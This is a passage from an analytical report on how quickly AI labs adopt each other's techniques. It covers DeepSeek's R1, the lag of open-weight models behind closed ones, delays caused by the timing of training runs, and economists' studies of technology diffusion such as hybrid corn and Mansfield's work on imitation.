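Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so training stops reinforcing a good answer once it has become sufficiently more likely. Dᵢ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

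*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving larger advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When 8 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1, but when only one is correct, it gets 3.87.

The older standard algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to estimate how good an answer is, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO made the recipe cheaper and easier to run, but a lab could probably have got similar results without it.

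R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over training. The run took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 chips. R1, which also learned from example solutions and human preferences to make its answers easier to read, took another 80 hours or so. All of this training was post-training on a base model that DeepSeek already had. A lab following o1 could start from its own latest finished model instead of doing the full pretraining run that replicating GPT-3 required.

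### Who matched o1, and on which tests

R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released with its announcement. The table gives percentages of correct answers. DeepSeek took the scores for the December version of o1 from OpenAI's reports.

| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on R1's outputs |
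|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| MATH, competition problems | 85.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 | 62.1 |

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close in competitive programming, with a rating of 2,029 against o1's 2,061. It was behind in science and well behind on short factual questions, where it scored 30.1 percent against o1's 47.0 percent. DeepSeek therefore caught up with o1 in four months mainly on problems whose answers a program can check.

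American rivals released their own reasoning models soon afterwards. xAI announced Grok-3 mini on 19 February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Neither company has disclosed its model's size. The two models score 141.2 and 142.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January, scores 141.6, so the three were about level by this measure.

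Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) repeats an unconfirmed, word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic rebuilt a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this is right, working out the method took less than a tenth of the five months that passed before Anthropic had a product. The claim is consistent with the small amount of compute that R1-Zero needed.

Independent groups reproduced DeepSeek's published recipe within about ten weeks, but on a model with about a twentieth of R1's parameters. They could compare their results with DeepSeek's own for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 47 percent on the AIME after being trained in the same way as R1-Zero. The Open-Reasoner-Zero project reported a slightly higher score in a paper of 31 March 2025, using PPO and about a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek. Earlier that month, a team from ByteDance and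 Tsinghua University had published DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. The team's first attempt, with ordinary GRPO, had reached only 30 percent, which suggests that DeepSeek's paper left out details that mattered. After several changes to the algorithm, the team reached 50 percent in half as many steps as DeepSeek.

Training a model on R1's outputs worked better at this size than repeating R1's training. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same Qwen base on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning, and the resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, compared with 47 percent for the model that repeated R1's training.

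### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Since R1, several organisations have estimated how many months the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a series of such estimates. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. For each benchmark, it measures the time between the first closed model and the first open one to cross each of a series of score thresholds. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a single index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate for hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute.

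| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Semafor | August 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 |
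| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is the most informative part of the table. Developers of open models may train on public test questions or tune their models to do well on them, which is harder with questions they can't see. The private figures could be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can degrade the results. Still, the eight-month gap on private benchmarks is probably closer to the true gap in general ability than the four-month gap on public ones. In the same analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

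All these numbers measure past lags. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same score GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models would take to reach that score.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Many developers of open models have far less compute than the leading labs. Ho estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and asks whether a lab at that disadvantage can compensate for it.

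Ho doubts that better ideas will be enough. DeepSeek invented MLA and GRPO, but richer labs developed scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Those labs can also run more experiments, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much.

A poorer lab can also learn from richer ones through gossip, by hiring their staff, or by working backwards from public information. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 percent on the main accuracy measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. Researchers have also left OpenAI for the smaller Mistral, but the largest labs gain knowledge too, because researchers join them from universities and they read everything the smaller labs publish. Even a lab that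 understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend only a small share of their compute on final runs, which suggests that they have to test their rivals' conclusions themselves.

Ho expects distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, to help rival labs most. It takes little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of examples for its small models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though not tenfold. Smaller models benefit less. The AIME score of DeepSeek's distilled models falls from 72.6 percent at 32 billion parameters to 28.9 percent at 1.5 billion.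 A lab that wants broad reasoning ability probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and the leading labs can keep their best models away from labs that would copy them.

Matching an existing model also takes less compute over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a lab with a tenth of the original compute could match a model seven to ten months later. This is close to the gap on private benchmarks, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because MIRI's forecast for the following year ranges from 2-fold to 200-fold.

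### Parallel work, leaks or copying

A very short gap between rival releases is evidence against copying. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* cites GLM-5, which Z.ai released within a week of Claude Opus 4.6 and many people described as a cheap equivalent. Z.ai can't have pretrained a 744-billion-parameter model in a week, so it must have been building GLM-5 long before Opus 4.6 came out. The two models weren't equivalent either, since Epoch AI scores GLM-5 at 146.6 and Opus 4.6 at 155.3, a slightly larger difference than between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

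DeepSeek may have learned from o1 in the four months between o1's announcement and R1, which would have been long enough. But much of the work was older. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in February 2024, in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024), and used it to improve the mathematical reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model. That was seven months before o1's announcement, and DeepSeek took eleven months to get from publishing GRPO to R1. o1 may have shown DeepSeek that an approach it was already exploring deserved a much larger run, roughly as GPT-3 did for DeepMind.

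OpenAI has alleged to US lawmakers that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies deliberately adding such data in the final phase of pretraining. Those answers may have made the base model better at reasoning, but they are unlikely to explain most of R1-Zero's improvement, which came during reinforcement learning without any example solutions. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw reasoning, which would have been the most useful output to copy.

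Leaks may have helped DeepSeek reproduce OpenAI's o1. Reuters reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI called Q* in November 2023, ten months before o1, so the general direction was already known. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek knew more than the press did. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that leaks of this kind are common in other industries too.

Delayed announcements distort these gaps, just as they distort adoption lags. OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before September 2024, so DeepSeek was more than 4.3 months behind.

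## How the timing of training runs delays new techniques

After a lab has tested a technique and built it into its software, the lab still needs a training run that can use it. If the lab starts a run every six months, a technique that is ready to use takes about eight months on average to reach a released model. That is longer than some recent techniques took to get from publication into a frontier system. Labs can avoid most of this wait when they can add the technique to a model they have already trained.

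### Why teams freeze the design

By the time a large run starts, the team has used smaller runs to choose a learning rate, a batch size and the dimensions of every layer for one design. Engineers have also worked out how to split the model across thousands of chips. A late change to one layer can invalidate any of these choices, and the team has no time left to repeat the tests.

Suppose a new layer would save 5 percent of the compute but has a 10 percent chance of causing a fault that forces the team to restart from halfway through the run. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent of the run, which cancels the saving even before counting the delay to the release. If further testing cut the risk to 1 percent, the expected loss would fall to 0.5 percent, and the layer would be well worth adding to the next run.

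A team can also change the design partway through a run and keep the existing weights, but the model may learn less efficiently than one trained with the final design from the start. A commenter on *The longest training run* (2022), an analysis of how long runs should last, cites OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. Engineers kept changing its design and settings during training. When they later trained the final design from scratch, it needed only 20 percent as much training. Returning to an earlier saved copy of the model doesn't always undo a problem. The same commenter mentions BigGAN, an image generator whose training still broke down after researchers returned to copies from thousands of steps earlier.

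### The average wait

Suppose runs start every T months, pretraining lasts D months, and post-training and testing take P months. A technique that becomes ready at a random moment then reaches users after:

average wait = T/2 + D + P

With T = 6, D = 3 and P = 2, the average delay is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 months. A technique that is ready just before a run starts takes 5 months, and one that just misses the start takes 11. If the team freezes the design a month before the run, all three figures rise by a month.

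Irregularly spaced training runs make the average wait longer, because more techniques become ready during long gaps than during short ones. If runs start every six months, a technique waits an average of three months for the next one. If the gaps alternate between three and nine months, the average gap is still six months, but the average wait rises to (3 × 1.5 + 9 × 4.5)/12 = 3.75 months.

OpenAI may have had a much longer gap. In the forum series *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says it is widely known that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is right, some techniques that were ready in 2024 waited until 2026. Others probably didn't wait that long, since OpenAI released GPT-4.5, another newly pretrained model,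 in February 2025.

### How long a run should last

*Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025) collects the training times of 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

This growth has an economic limit. A lab that has to finish by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. If a dollar's worth of chips does more useful computation each year, growing at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on that date achieves an amount proportional to:

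L · e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1/g. *The longest training run* assumed that chips improved by about a third each year and algorithms 44-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. These rates give g = 0.82 and a limit of 1.22 years, or about 15 months. Epoch AI's later estimate uses a similar rate for chips but a threefold yearly improvement for algorithms, which gives g = 1.40 and a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The older figure for algorithms came from image recognition and predated much of the progress in language models. If training runs keep getting longer at the same rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

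By the same formula, a six-month run achieves 94 percent as much as an 8.6-month run, and a three-month run achieves 67 percent. A lab that trains for six months instead of 8.6 loses little compute and can freeze its design more than two months later.

Labs don't seem to choose the length of their runs by this calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 runs, the longest of which took six months. The chips used were on average two and a half years old, so the labs were not delaying their runs to get the newest ones. In a comment on that post, a researcher at Epoch AI suggests that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

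In November 2026, gw cited outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. Counting back from May 2027 at a growth rate of 1.4-fold a year gives about seven months for November 2026. If the outside estimates are right, the largest runs stopped getting longer well before they reached the economic limit.

### From the start of training to release

Companies seldom publish when a training run began, so complete timelines are rare. Meta's OPT-175B took six to seven months from the start of the project to publication, including about four after training ended. Meta released LLaMA faster, about three months after training began.

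OpenAI spent about seven months on further training and testing of GPT-4 before releasing it. Raising P from 2 to 7 in the formula increases the average wait from 8 to 13 months. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took less than two weeks of computing time, although preparing the data and testing the model took additional time. P varies widely between these projects and depends heavily on how much testing a developer wants to do before release.

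### More releases than pretraining runs

Labs release models far more often than every six months. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, a newsletter article, calculates the average number of days between major releases:

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |

Most of OpenAI's model releases can't have needed a new pretraining run of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models in the record since GPT-3.5, or about one every four to five months. Epoch AI's list of model scores has 27 OpenAI entries from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, even though it stops almost a year earlier. Some of the 27 are small models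 or updates, and OpenAI may have left some base models out of its record, so the two counts give only a rough ratio.

Frontier models can also improve between pretraining runs. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex 56 days later and GPT-5.4 Pro 28 days after that, and each set a new high on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as important but "boring" and writes that most of the attention goes to reinforcement learning and the software around the model.

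The wait for a post-training technique depends on the time between releases. If a lab releases a model every 35 days and post-training takes two months, a new technique waits an average of 0.6 months for the next post-training run to start and reaches users 2 months later, for a total of 2.6 months. Segreto warns against extrapolating the trend toward more frequent releases, because part of it came from a switch to smaller updates, and labs can make that switch only once. More frequent releases don't shorten the wait for a technique that needs a new base model.

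### Getting a technique in sooner

A lab with enough chips can shorten the delay by staggering its runs. If two teams each start a run every six months, three months apart, a new technique waits an average of 1.5 months for the next start instead of 3, and the total delay falls from 8 months to 6.5. This works only if the second team has its own chips. If the two runs share one cluster and each takes six months instead of three, the total delay is 1.5 + 6 + 2 = 9.5 months, which is longer than the 8 months without staggering.

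Labs also try techniques in smaller models, which take less time to train. Ant Group used Kimi Delta Attention in a Ling model in August 2026. In October it released a 560-billion-parameter model that, according to Raschka, extends the design of Ling 3.0 Flash to 72 layers. A smaller model reaches users sooner and may reveal faults, but the technique still can't reach a frontier system until the lab does a large training run.

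Developers can make some changes to a run that has already started. According to research notes on Kimi K3, Moonshot increased the length of the training texts in four stages, from about 8,000 tokens to a million. Moonshot had planned these stages in advance. Epoch AI thinks developers can also add new chips during a run, with some engineering effort. However, members of EleutherAI's online community claimed that GPT-4's training took longer because OpenAI changed hardware midway.

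The most useful way to avoid a long wait for the next training run is to convert a finished model. Ainslie and colleagues converted ordinary attention to grouped-query attention by averaging the key and value weights of the heads in each group, then training the model for another 5 percent of its original pretraining steps. For a model that took three months to pretrain, the extra training would take four or five days on the same chips.

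DeepSeek added sparse attention, which reads only selected earlier tokens, to its V3.1 model in two stages. It first trained the new indexer on 2.1 billion tokens while the rest of the model stayed fixed. It then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6 percent as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used.

Moonshot did something similar at a larger scale when it switched 24 of Kimi K3's layers to DeepSeek's sparse attention for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a post-trained version of K3. Moonshot made the model available on 23 October, 14 weeks after announcing K3, and released the weights in early November. A converted model can clearly be a frontier system, since *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 53 for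 GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, Moonshot also gave K3.1 Pro much more post-training than K3, which probably explains most of its improvement.

Other developers can now use conversion too. A 309-billion-parameter model released in September 2026 has the same design as MiMo-V2.5, except that sparse attention layers replace its nine full-attention layers.

### Techniques that need a new pretraining run

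These conversions need little further training because the model computes nearly the same thing afterwards as before. Averaged keys and values resemble the originals, and the indexer learns to pick the tokens that already received the most attention.

Other changes disturb much more of the model. Each layer has learned to work with the running total of the earlier layers' outputs, so a new residual path or a different placement of the normalization layers can change the inputs to every layer. Linear attention has to compress a long text into a fixed-size state, which ordinary attention does not do. A new optimizer such as Muon brings its full benefit only in a run that uses it from the start.

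Better pretraining data is also hard to add afterwards, and it may matter more than any change to the network. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while newer models and training methods improved it 3.7-fold. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP and the tests were fairly easy, so the ratio may differ for frontier systems. A lab can get part of the benefit by adding good data late in training, but the run will already have used most of its compute on the older data.

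The table applies the earlier figures (a new run every six months, a release every 35 days and two months of post-training) to each kind of technique.

| Technique | Earliest opportunity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Exact speed-up, such as FlashAttention | During a run or after it | Days |
| Post-training method | Next release | 2.6 months |
| Grouped-query or sparse attention | Next release, after a short conversion | About 2.8 months |
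| Optimizer, residual path or pretraining data | Next pretraining run | 8 months |

### Whether labs could train more often

The interval between runs limits how fast a lab can adopt some techniques, but the lab chooses that interval. If it replaces a three-month run every six months with a one-month run every two months, the average wait falls from 8 months to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. On the same chips, each run then has a third of the compute. At Epoch AI's estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, the lab would need about a year of progress to make up the difference. That is a large sacrifice today, but shorter runs become more attractive when newer techniques bring larger gains or a rival's release makes waiting more harmful.

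The economic limit on run length also falls when algorithms improve faster. If they improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, 1/g would fall from 8.6 months to 4.6. By this calculation, a three-month run would be too long only if algorithms improved more than about 40-fold a year. Below that rate, a lab that shortens its three-month runs gives up some compute in order to release sooner.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a lab can use a twofold efficiency gain to train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. In its rough model of fully automated research, the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires one more doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20 percent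 longer. In a second calculation, where training runs still take 100 days when automation arrives, retraining makes the acceleration take about three times as long. Retraining therefore causes much less delay if labs start shortening their runs early.

Labs could also move towards longer runs. A lab that did 8.6-month training runs back to back on a single cluster would have an average wait of 4.3 + 8.6 + 2, or about 15 months.

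There are limits to how much shorter runs can reduce the delay. Training the same model in half the time takes twice as many chips, which have to work together efficiently even though the training steps still happen in order. In the example with one-month runs, post-training and testing still take two months, which is half of the wait. More chips would speed up the reinforcement learning but do little for the parts that depend on human testers.

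## What economists have found about the time technologies take to spread

Economists usually measure the spread of a technology in years or decades. Hybrid corn took about four years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the corn planted in Iowa, and countries have started using major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Most of these figures are a poor guide to how soon a frontier lab will adopt a rival's technique, because they don't measure how quickly firms copy their rivals. Studies of rival manufacturers come closest and found delays of months to a few years.

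### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and it yields roughly 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. Researchers proposed the method in 1908 and found a practical way to produce the seed in 1918, but farmers bought little of it until the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied the share of corn land planted with hybrids in 31 American states. In Iowa it rose from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. Nearly everywhere, the share grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling. He summarised each state with a logistic curve:

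P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b sets the speed, and a moves the curve earlier or later. P is a tenth of K when a + bt is −2.2, and nine tenths of K when it is +2.2. The time between those points therefore depends only on b:

time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling = 4.4/b

| State | Year at 10% of ceiling | b, per year | Ceiling | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
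| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 years |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 years |

Alabama started adopting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa, and its adoption then took about four years longer to climb. The late start was mostly due to the supply of seed. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing", because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region. Seed companies entered the most profitable markets first, and good hybrids did not reach much of the South until the mid-1940s. A lag counted from 1918 includes the years when southern farmers could not buy suitable seed, so it overstates how long they took to adopt it. The lag for Hyper-Connections has the same problem, because for most of that period the published version had a fault that appeared in large models.

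Farmers' profits explained much of the difference in speed. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high. Two variables, the earlier yield and the average corn acreage per farm, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed between states. Griliches suggested that a technology with a large gain spreads faster partly because farmers need fewer trials to notice the gain. Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that farmers did run trials, and that almost none planted their whole crop with hybrids the first time.

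### How quickly companies imitate one another

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, followed twelve important innovations as they spread among firms in four industries: coal, steel, railways and brewing. His model assumes that firms which haven't adopted a technique are more likely to do so once others have. In simplified form:

new adopters per year = b × share of firms that have adopted × number that have not

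Suppose there are 20 firms and b is 0.5. With 2 adopters, the model predicts 0.5 × 0.1 × 18 = 0.9 new adopters a year. With 10 adopters it predicts 2.5, and with 18 it predicts 0.9 again. Adoption over time therefore follows the logistic curve that Griliches used.

Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* reports that an innovation took five to ten years on average to reach half the firms. Its profitability and the investment it required explained about nine tenths of the differences in how fast innovations spread. This close fit is limited evidence for the model, since a model with several adjustable numbers can easily fit twelve cases.

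Technologies also took time to spread within a firm. In a later study of 30 railways, more than 70 percent took over eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives. Most of the innovations Mansfield studied were heavy equipment like this, such as coke ovens and mining machines, so a firm whose old equipment still worked had a good reason to wait.

Mansfield later studied how rivals learn about new technology, which is closer to the situation of AI labs. In 1985 he reported, using data from 100 American firms, that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Those figures measure only how long information takes to spread, since a company that knows how a rival's product works still has to build its own.

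For the building stage, Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitating a product took about 70 percent as long as developing the original and cost about 65 percent as much. But for about half the products, imitation took either less than 40 percent of the original development time or more than 100 percent. Fourteen of the products had no imitator yet, so their figures are the innovators' own estimates.

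Together, the two results show why early information matters. Suppose a company develops a product in 24 months and a rival hears of the project after 15. If the rival starts immediately and needs 70 percent as long, it launches in month 32, eight months after the original. If it waits for the original to launch before starting, it comes out 17 months behind. If the original takes only 12 months, it launches before the rival would have heard of the project, so the rival starts at the launch and is again about eight months behind.

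### Factories, countries and scientific papers

The best-known example of a technology that spread slowly is the electric motor. In his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

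Older factories had one large steam engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. An owner who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let engineers arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. These changes often required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap old ones that still made money. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

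In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. They found that countries first used a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They often had no record of that first use, so they inferred it from the later growth of quantities such as shipping tonnage or electricity output. The average lag was over a century for steam and motor ships but less than twenty years for personal computers. These are averages across countries, including poor ones without the roads, power lines or incomes that a technology needed.

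Another group of studies measures the time from scientific research to commercial use. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) asked companies which of their innovations had depended on recent academic research. About 11 percent of new products could not have been developed without it or would have been substantially delayed, and the average time from the research to the first sale was about seven years. Mansfield counted only research that was at most 15 years old, so his average leaves out the slowest cases.

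In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers. They found that 61 percent of the patents led back to a paper, directly or through other patents, and 80 percent of papers with at least one citation led forward to a patent. This shows that science and invention are closely connected, but citations don't show when companies used an idea, and companies never use many of their patents.

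### Which comparison fits frontier labs

| Subject | Start | End | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' knowledge of a new product | Development of the product | Rivals know how it works | About 1 year |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 10% of plantings | 90% of plantings | 4 years |
| Industrial equipment | First commercial use | Half of the large firms | 5–10 years |
| Academic research | Research finding | First sale of a product | 7 years |
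| Electric motors in factories | First power stations | Half of factory power | 40 years |
| Major inventions across countries | Invention | First use in a country | 45 years |

The long averages measure events that have no counterpart in the adoption of a new attention layer. The AI equivalent of the 45-year figure would be the time until people in an average country started using language models. The equivalent of David's figure would be the time until half of all companies had reorganised their work around them. Both could take decades even if every lab adopted every useful technique within a week. An average over countries also includes late adopters, while first adoption by a frontier lab is the earliest case in a group.

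Frontier labs are few, rich and expert, and they compete directly. They mostly adopt designs and software that they can copy for free, and they rarely have to scrap equipment. In these ways they are more like the rival manufacturers Mansfield studied than like farmers or countries. Mansfield also found that companies that spend more on research adopt outside technology sooner, because their research staff can evaluate and adapt what others have invented. Frontier labs spend a very large share of their budgets on research, so they should be near the fast end of his range.

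The eight months in the example above are close to the seven or eight months other developers took to adopt latent experts, mHC and attention residuals. The match is partly luck, because those developers saved time by having a full description on the first day, which Mansfield's firms did not, but needed more time to fit the technique into a large training run. Mansfield's figures on leaks are the better guide for secret techniques, although a year may be too long an estimate because AI researchers often change jobs and gossip.

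The inventions Mansfield studied and the hybrid corn Griliches studied were also all successes. These studies, like the catalogues of techniques in released models, can't show how often companies test an invention and drop it.

### A logistic curve for mixture-of-experts

The table of 53 well-known language models contains enough cases to fit Griliches's curve to the spread of mixture-of-experts. The fit below assumes a ceiling of 100 percent. Griliches drew a straight line through the logarithm of P/(K − P), which is undefined in periods when the share is 0 or 100 percent. The fit therefore uses maximum likelihood, which picks the a and b that make the observed counts most probable.

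| Period | Models | With experts | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% | under 1% |
| First half of 2024 | 8 | 1 | 13% | 3% |
| Second half of 2024 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 16% |
| First half of 2025 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 49% |
| Second half of 2025 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 84% |

The fitted b is 3.3 per year, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.4/3.3 = 1.3 years, or 16 months, from about August 2024 to December 2025. With so few models, the data are compatible with anything from nine months to four years. The true uncertainty is larger, because some entries share a design. The table also lists Qwen3 as dense, although its largest version is a mixture-of-experts model. Correcting that entry shortens the rise to 15 months.

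Mixture-of-experts therefore took about seven and a half years from the 2017 paper to reach 10 percent of these models, and then little more than a year to become normal. As with corn in Alabama, most of the delay came before use began to rise quickly. The date for reaching 10 percent is somewhat too late because the table leaves out Google's early mixture-of-experts models, but including them would not change the pattern much.

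For 2026 the curve predicts a share of at least 96 percent. All the largest models in Raschka's collection use experts, but only 76 percent of the whole year's models do, so a ceiling of 100 percent is too high for smaller ones. Hybrid corn had similar limits on poor, dry land in western Nebraska and Kansas, where it levelled off at 30 to 60 percent because the extra yield often didn't cover the price of the seed.

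A b of 3.3 is about three times Iowa's, but farmers could choose new seed only once a year, so they had about four chances to switch during Iowa's climb. If a lab starts a large training run every six months, it has about three chances in 16 months. By this measure, the farmers were nearly as quick as the labs.

Fitting a curve doesn't show why a technique spread. Metcalfe warns that changes in supply, falling costs and later improvements can affect the curve's shape, and that adoption can follow Mansfield's rule without producing a neat logistic curve. Some techniques don't follow a logistic curve at all. RoPE's share, for example, jumped almost at once when developers copied LLaMA.

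### How well the economic explanations carry over

Griliches and Mansfield both emphasised profit. The size of the gain alone predicts adoption lags in machine learning rather badly, since mixture-of-experts saved a great deal of compute and still took years. Adding Mansfield's second variable, the required investment, makes the prediction much better. Residual connections and FlashAttention brought large gains for little work and spread quickly, while mixture-of-experts, which took far more work, and RMSNorm, which offered little gain, spread more slowly. This is the order Mansfield's theory predicts, though four cases are too few to confirm it.

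The profit explanation also implies that labs should adopt small improvements faster as training runs grow. A 3 percent saving on a $10 million run is worth $300,000, which may not cover the cost of testing and engineering. On a $1 billion run, the same saving is worth $30 million. Large companies can still pass up an easy gain, as Google did when it chose the normalization for PaLM.

David's explanation, that an invention has to wait for complementary investments, best fits LSTMs and mixture-of-experts, which both had to wait for better hardware. But the comparison with factories is limited, because a factory owner in 1905 might have had to wait decades for an old building to wear out, whereas a lab replaces its chips every few years and its models more often.

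AI labs learn about new techniques differently from the firms in Mansfield's model, where each adoption makes the next more likely. A machine learning paper reaches all the labs at once, and one open-weight model that works can lead more developers to adopt a technique than a dozen closed ones. Mansfield also reviews sociologists' findings on farming, which fit AI better. Early users relied on information from outside their own circle, and later users copied the early ones. In AI, LLaMA and Mixtral were probably the early uses that other developers copied.

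Uncertainty slows labs much as it slowed farmers. Under the formula for the number of test runs, halving the gain quadruples the runs needed to confirm it, which is a version of Griliches's argument about small gains. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers may postpone a purchase when they expect a better version soon. Labs that keep ordinary residual connections while several replacements compete may be waiting for the same reason. If so, faster invention could delay the adoption of any single technique, even as models improve faster overall.

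Small trials were much more reliable for farmers than they are for AI labs. A farmer who planted five of his hundred acres with hybrid corn learned most of what he needed to know about the other ninety-five, and he could convert the farm a few fields at a time. A lab that tests a technique in a small model may draw the wrong conclusion about a large one. It also usually has to commit a whole pretraining run to the new design, because it can't train a tenth of a model with a different residual path and keep the old design for the rest.

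## Which parts of the lag automated AI researchers could shorten

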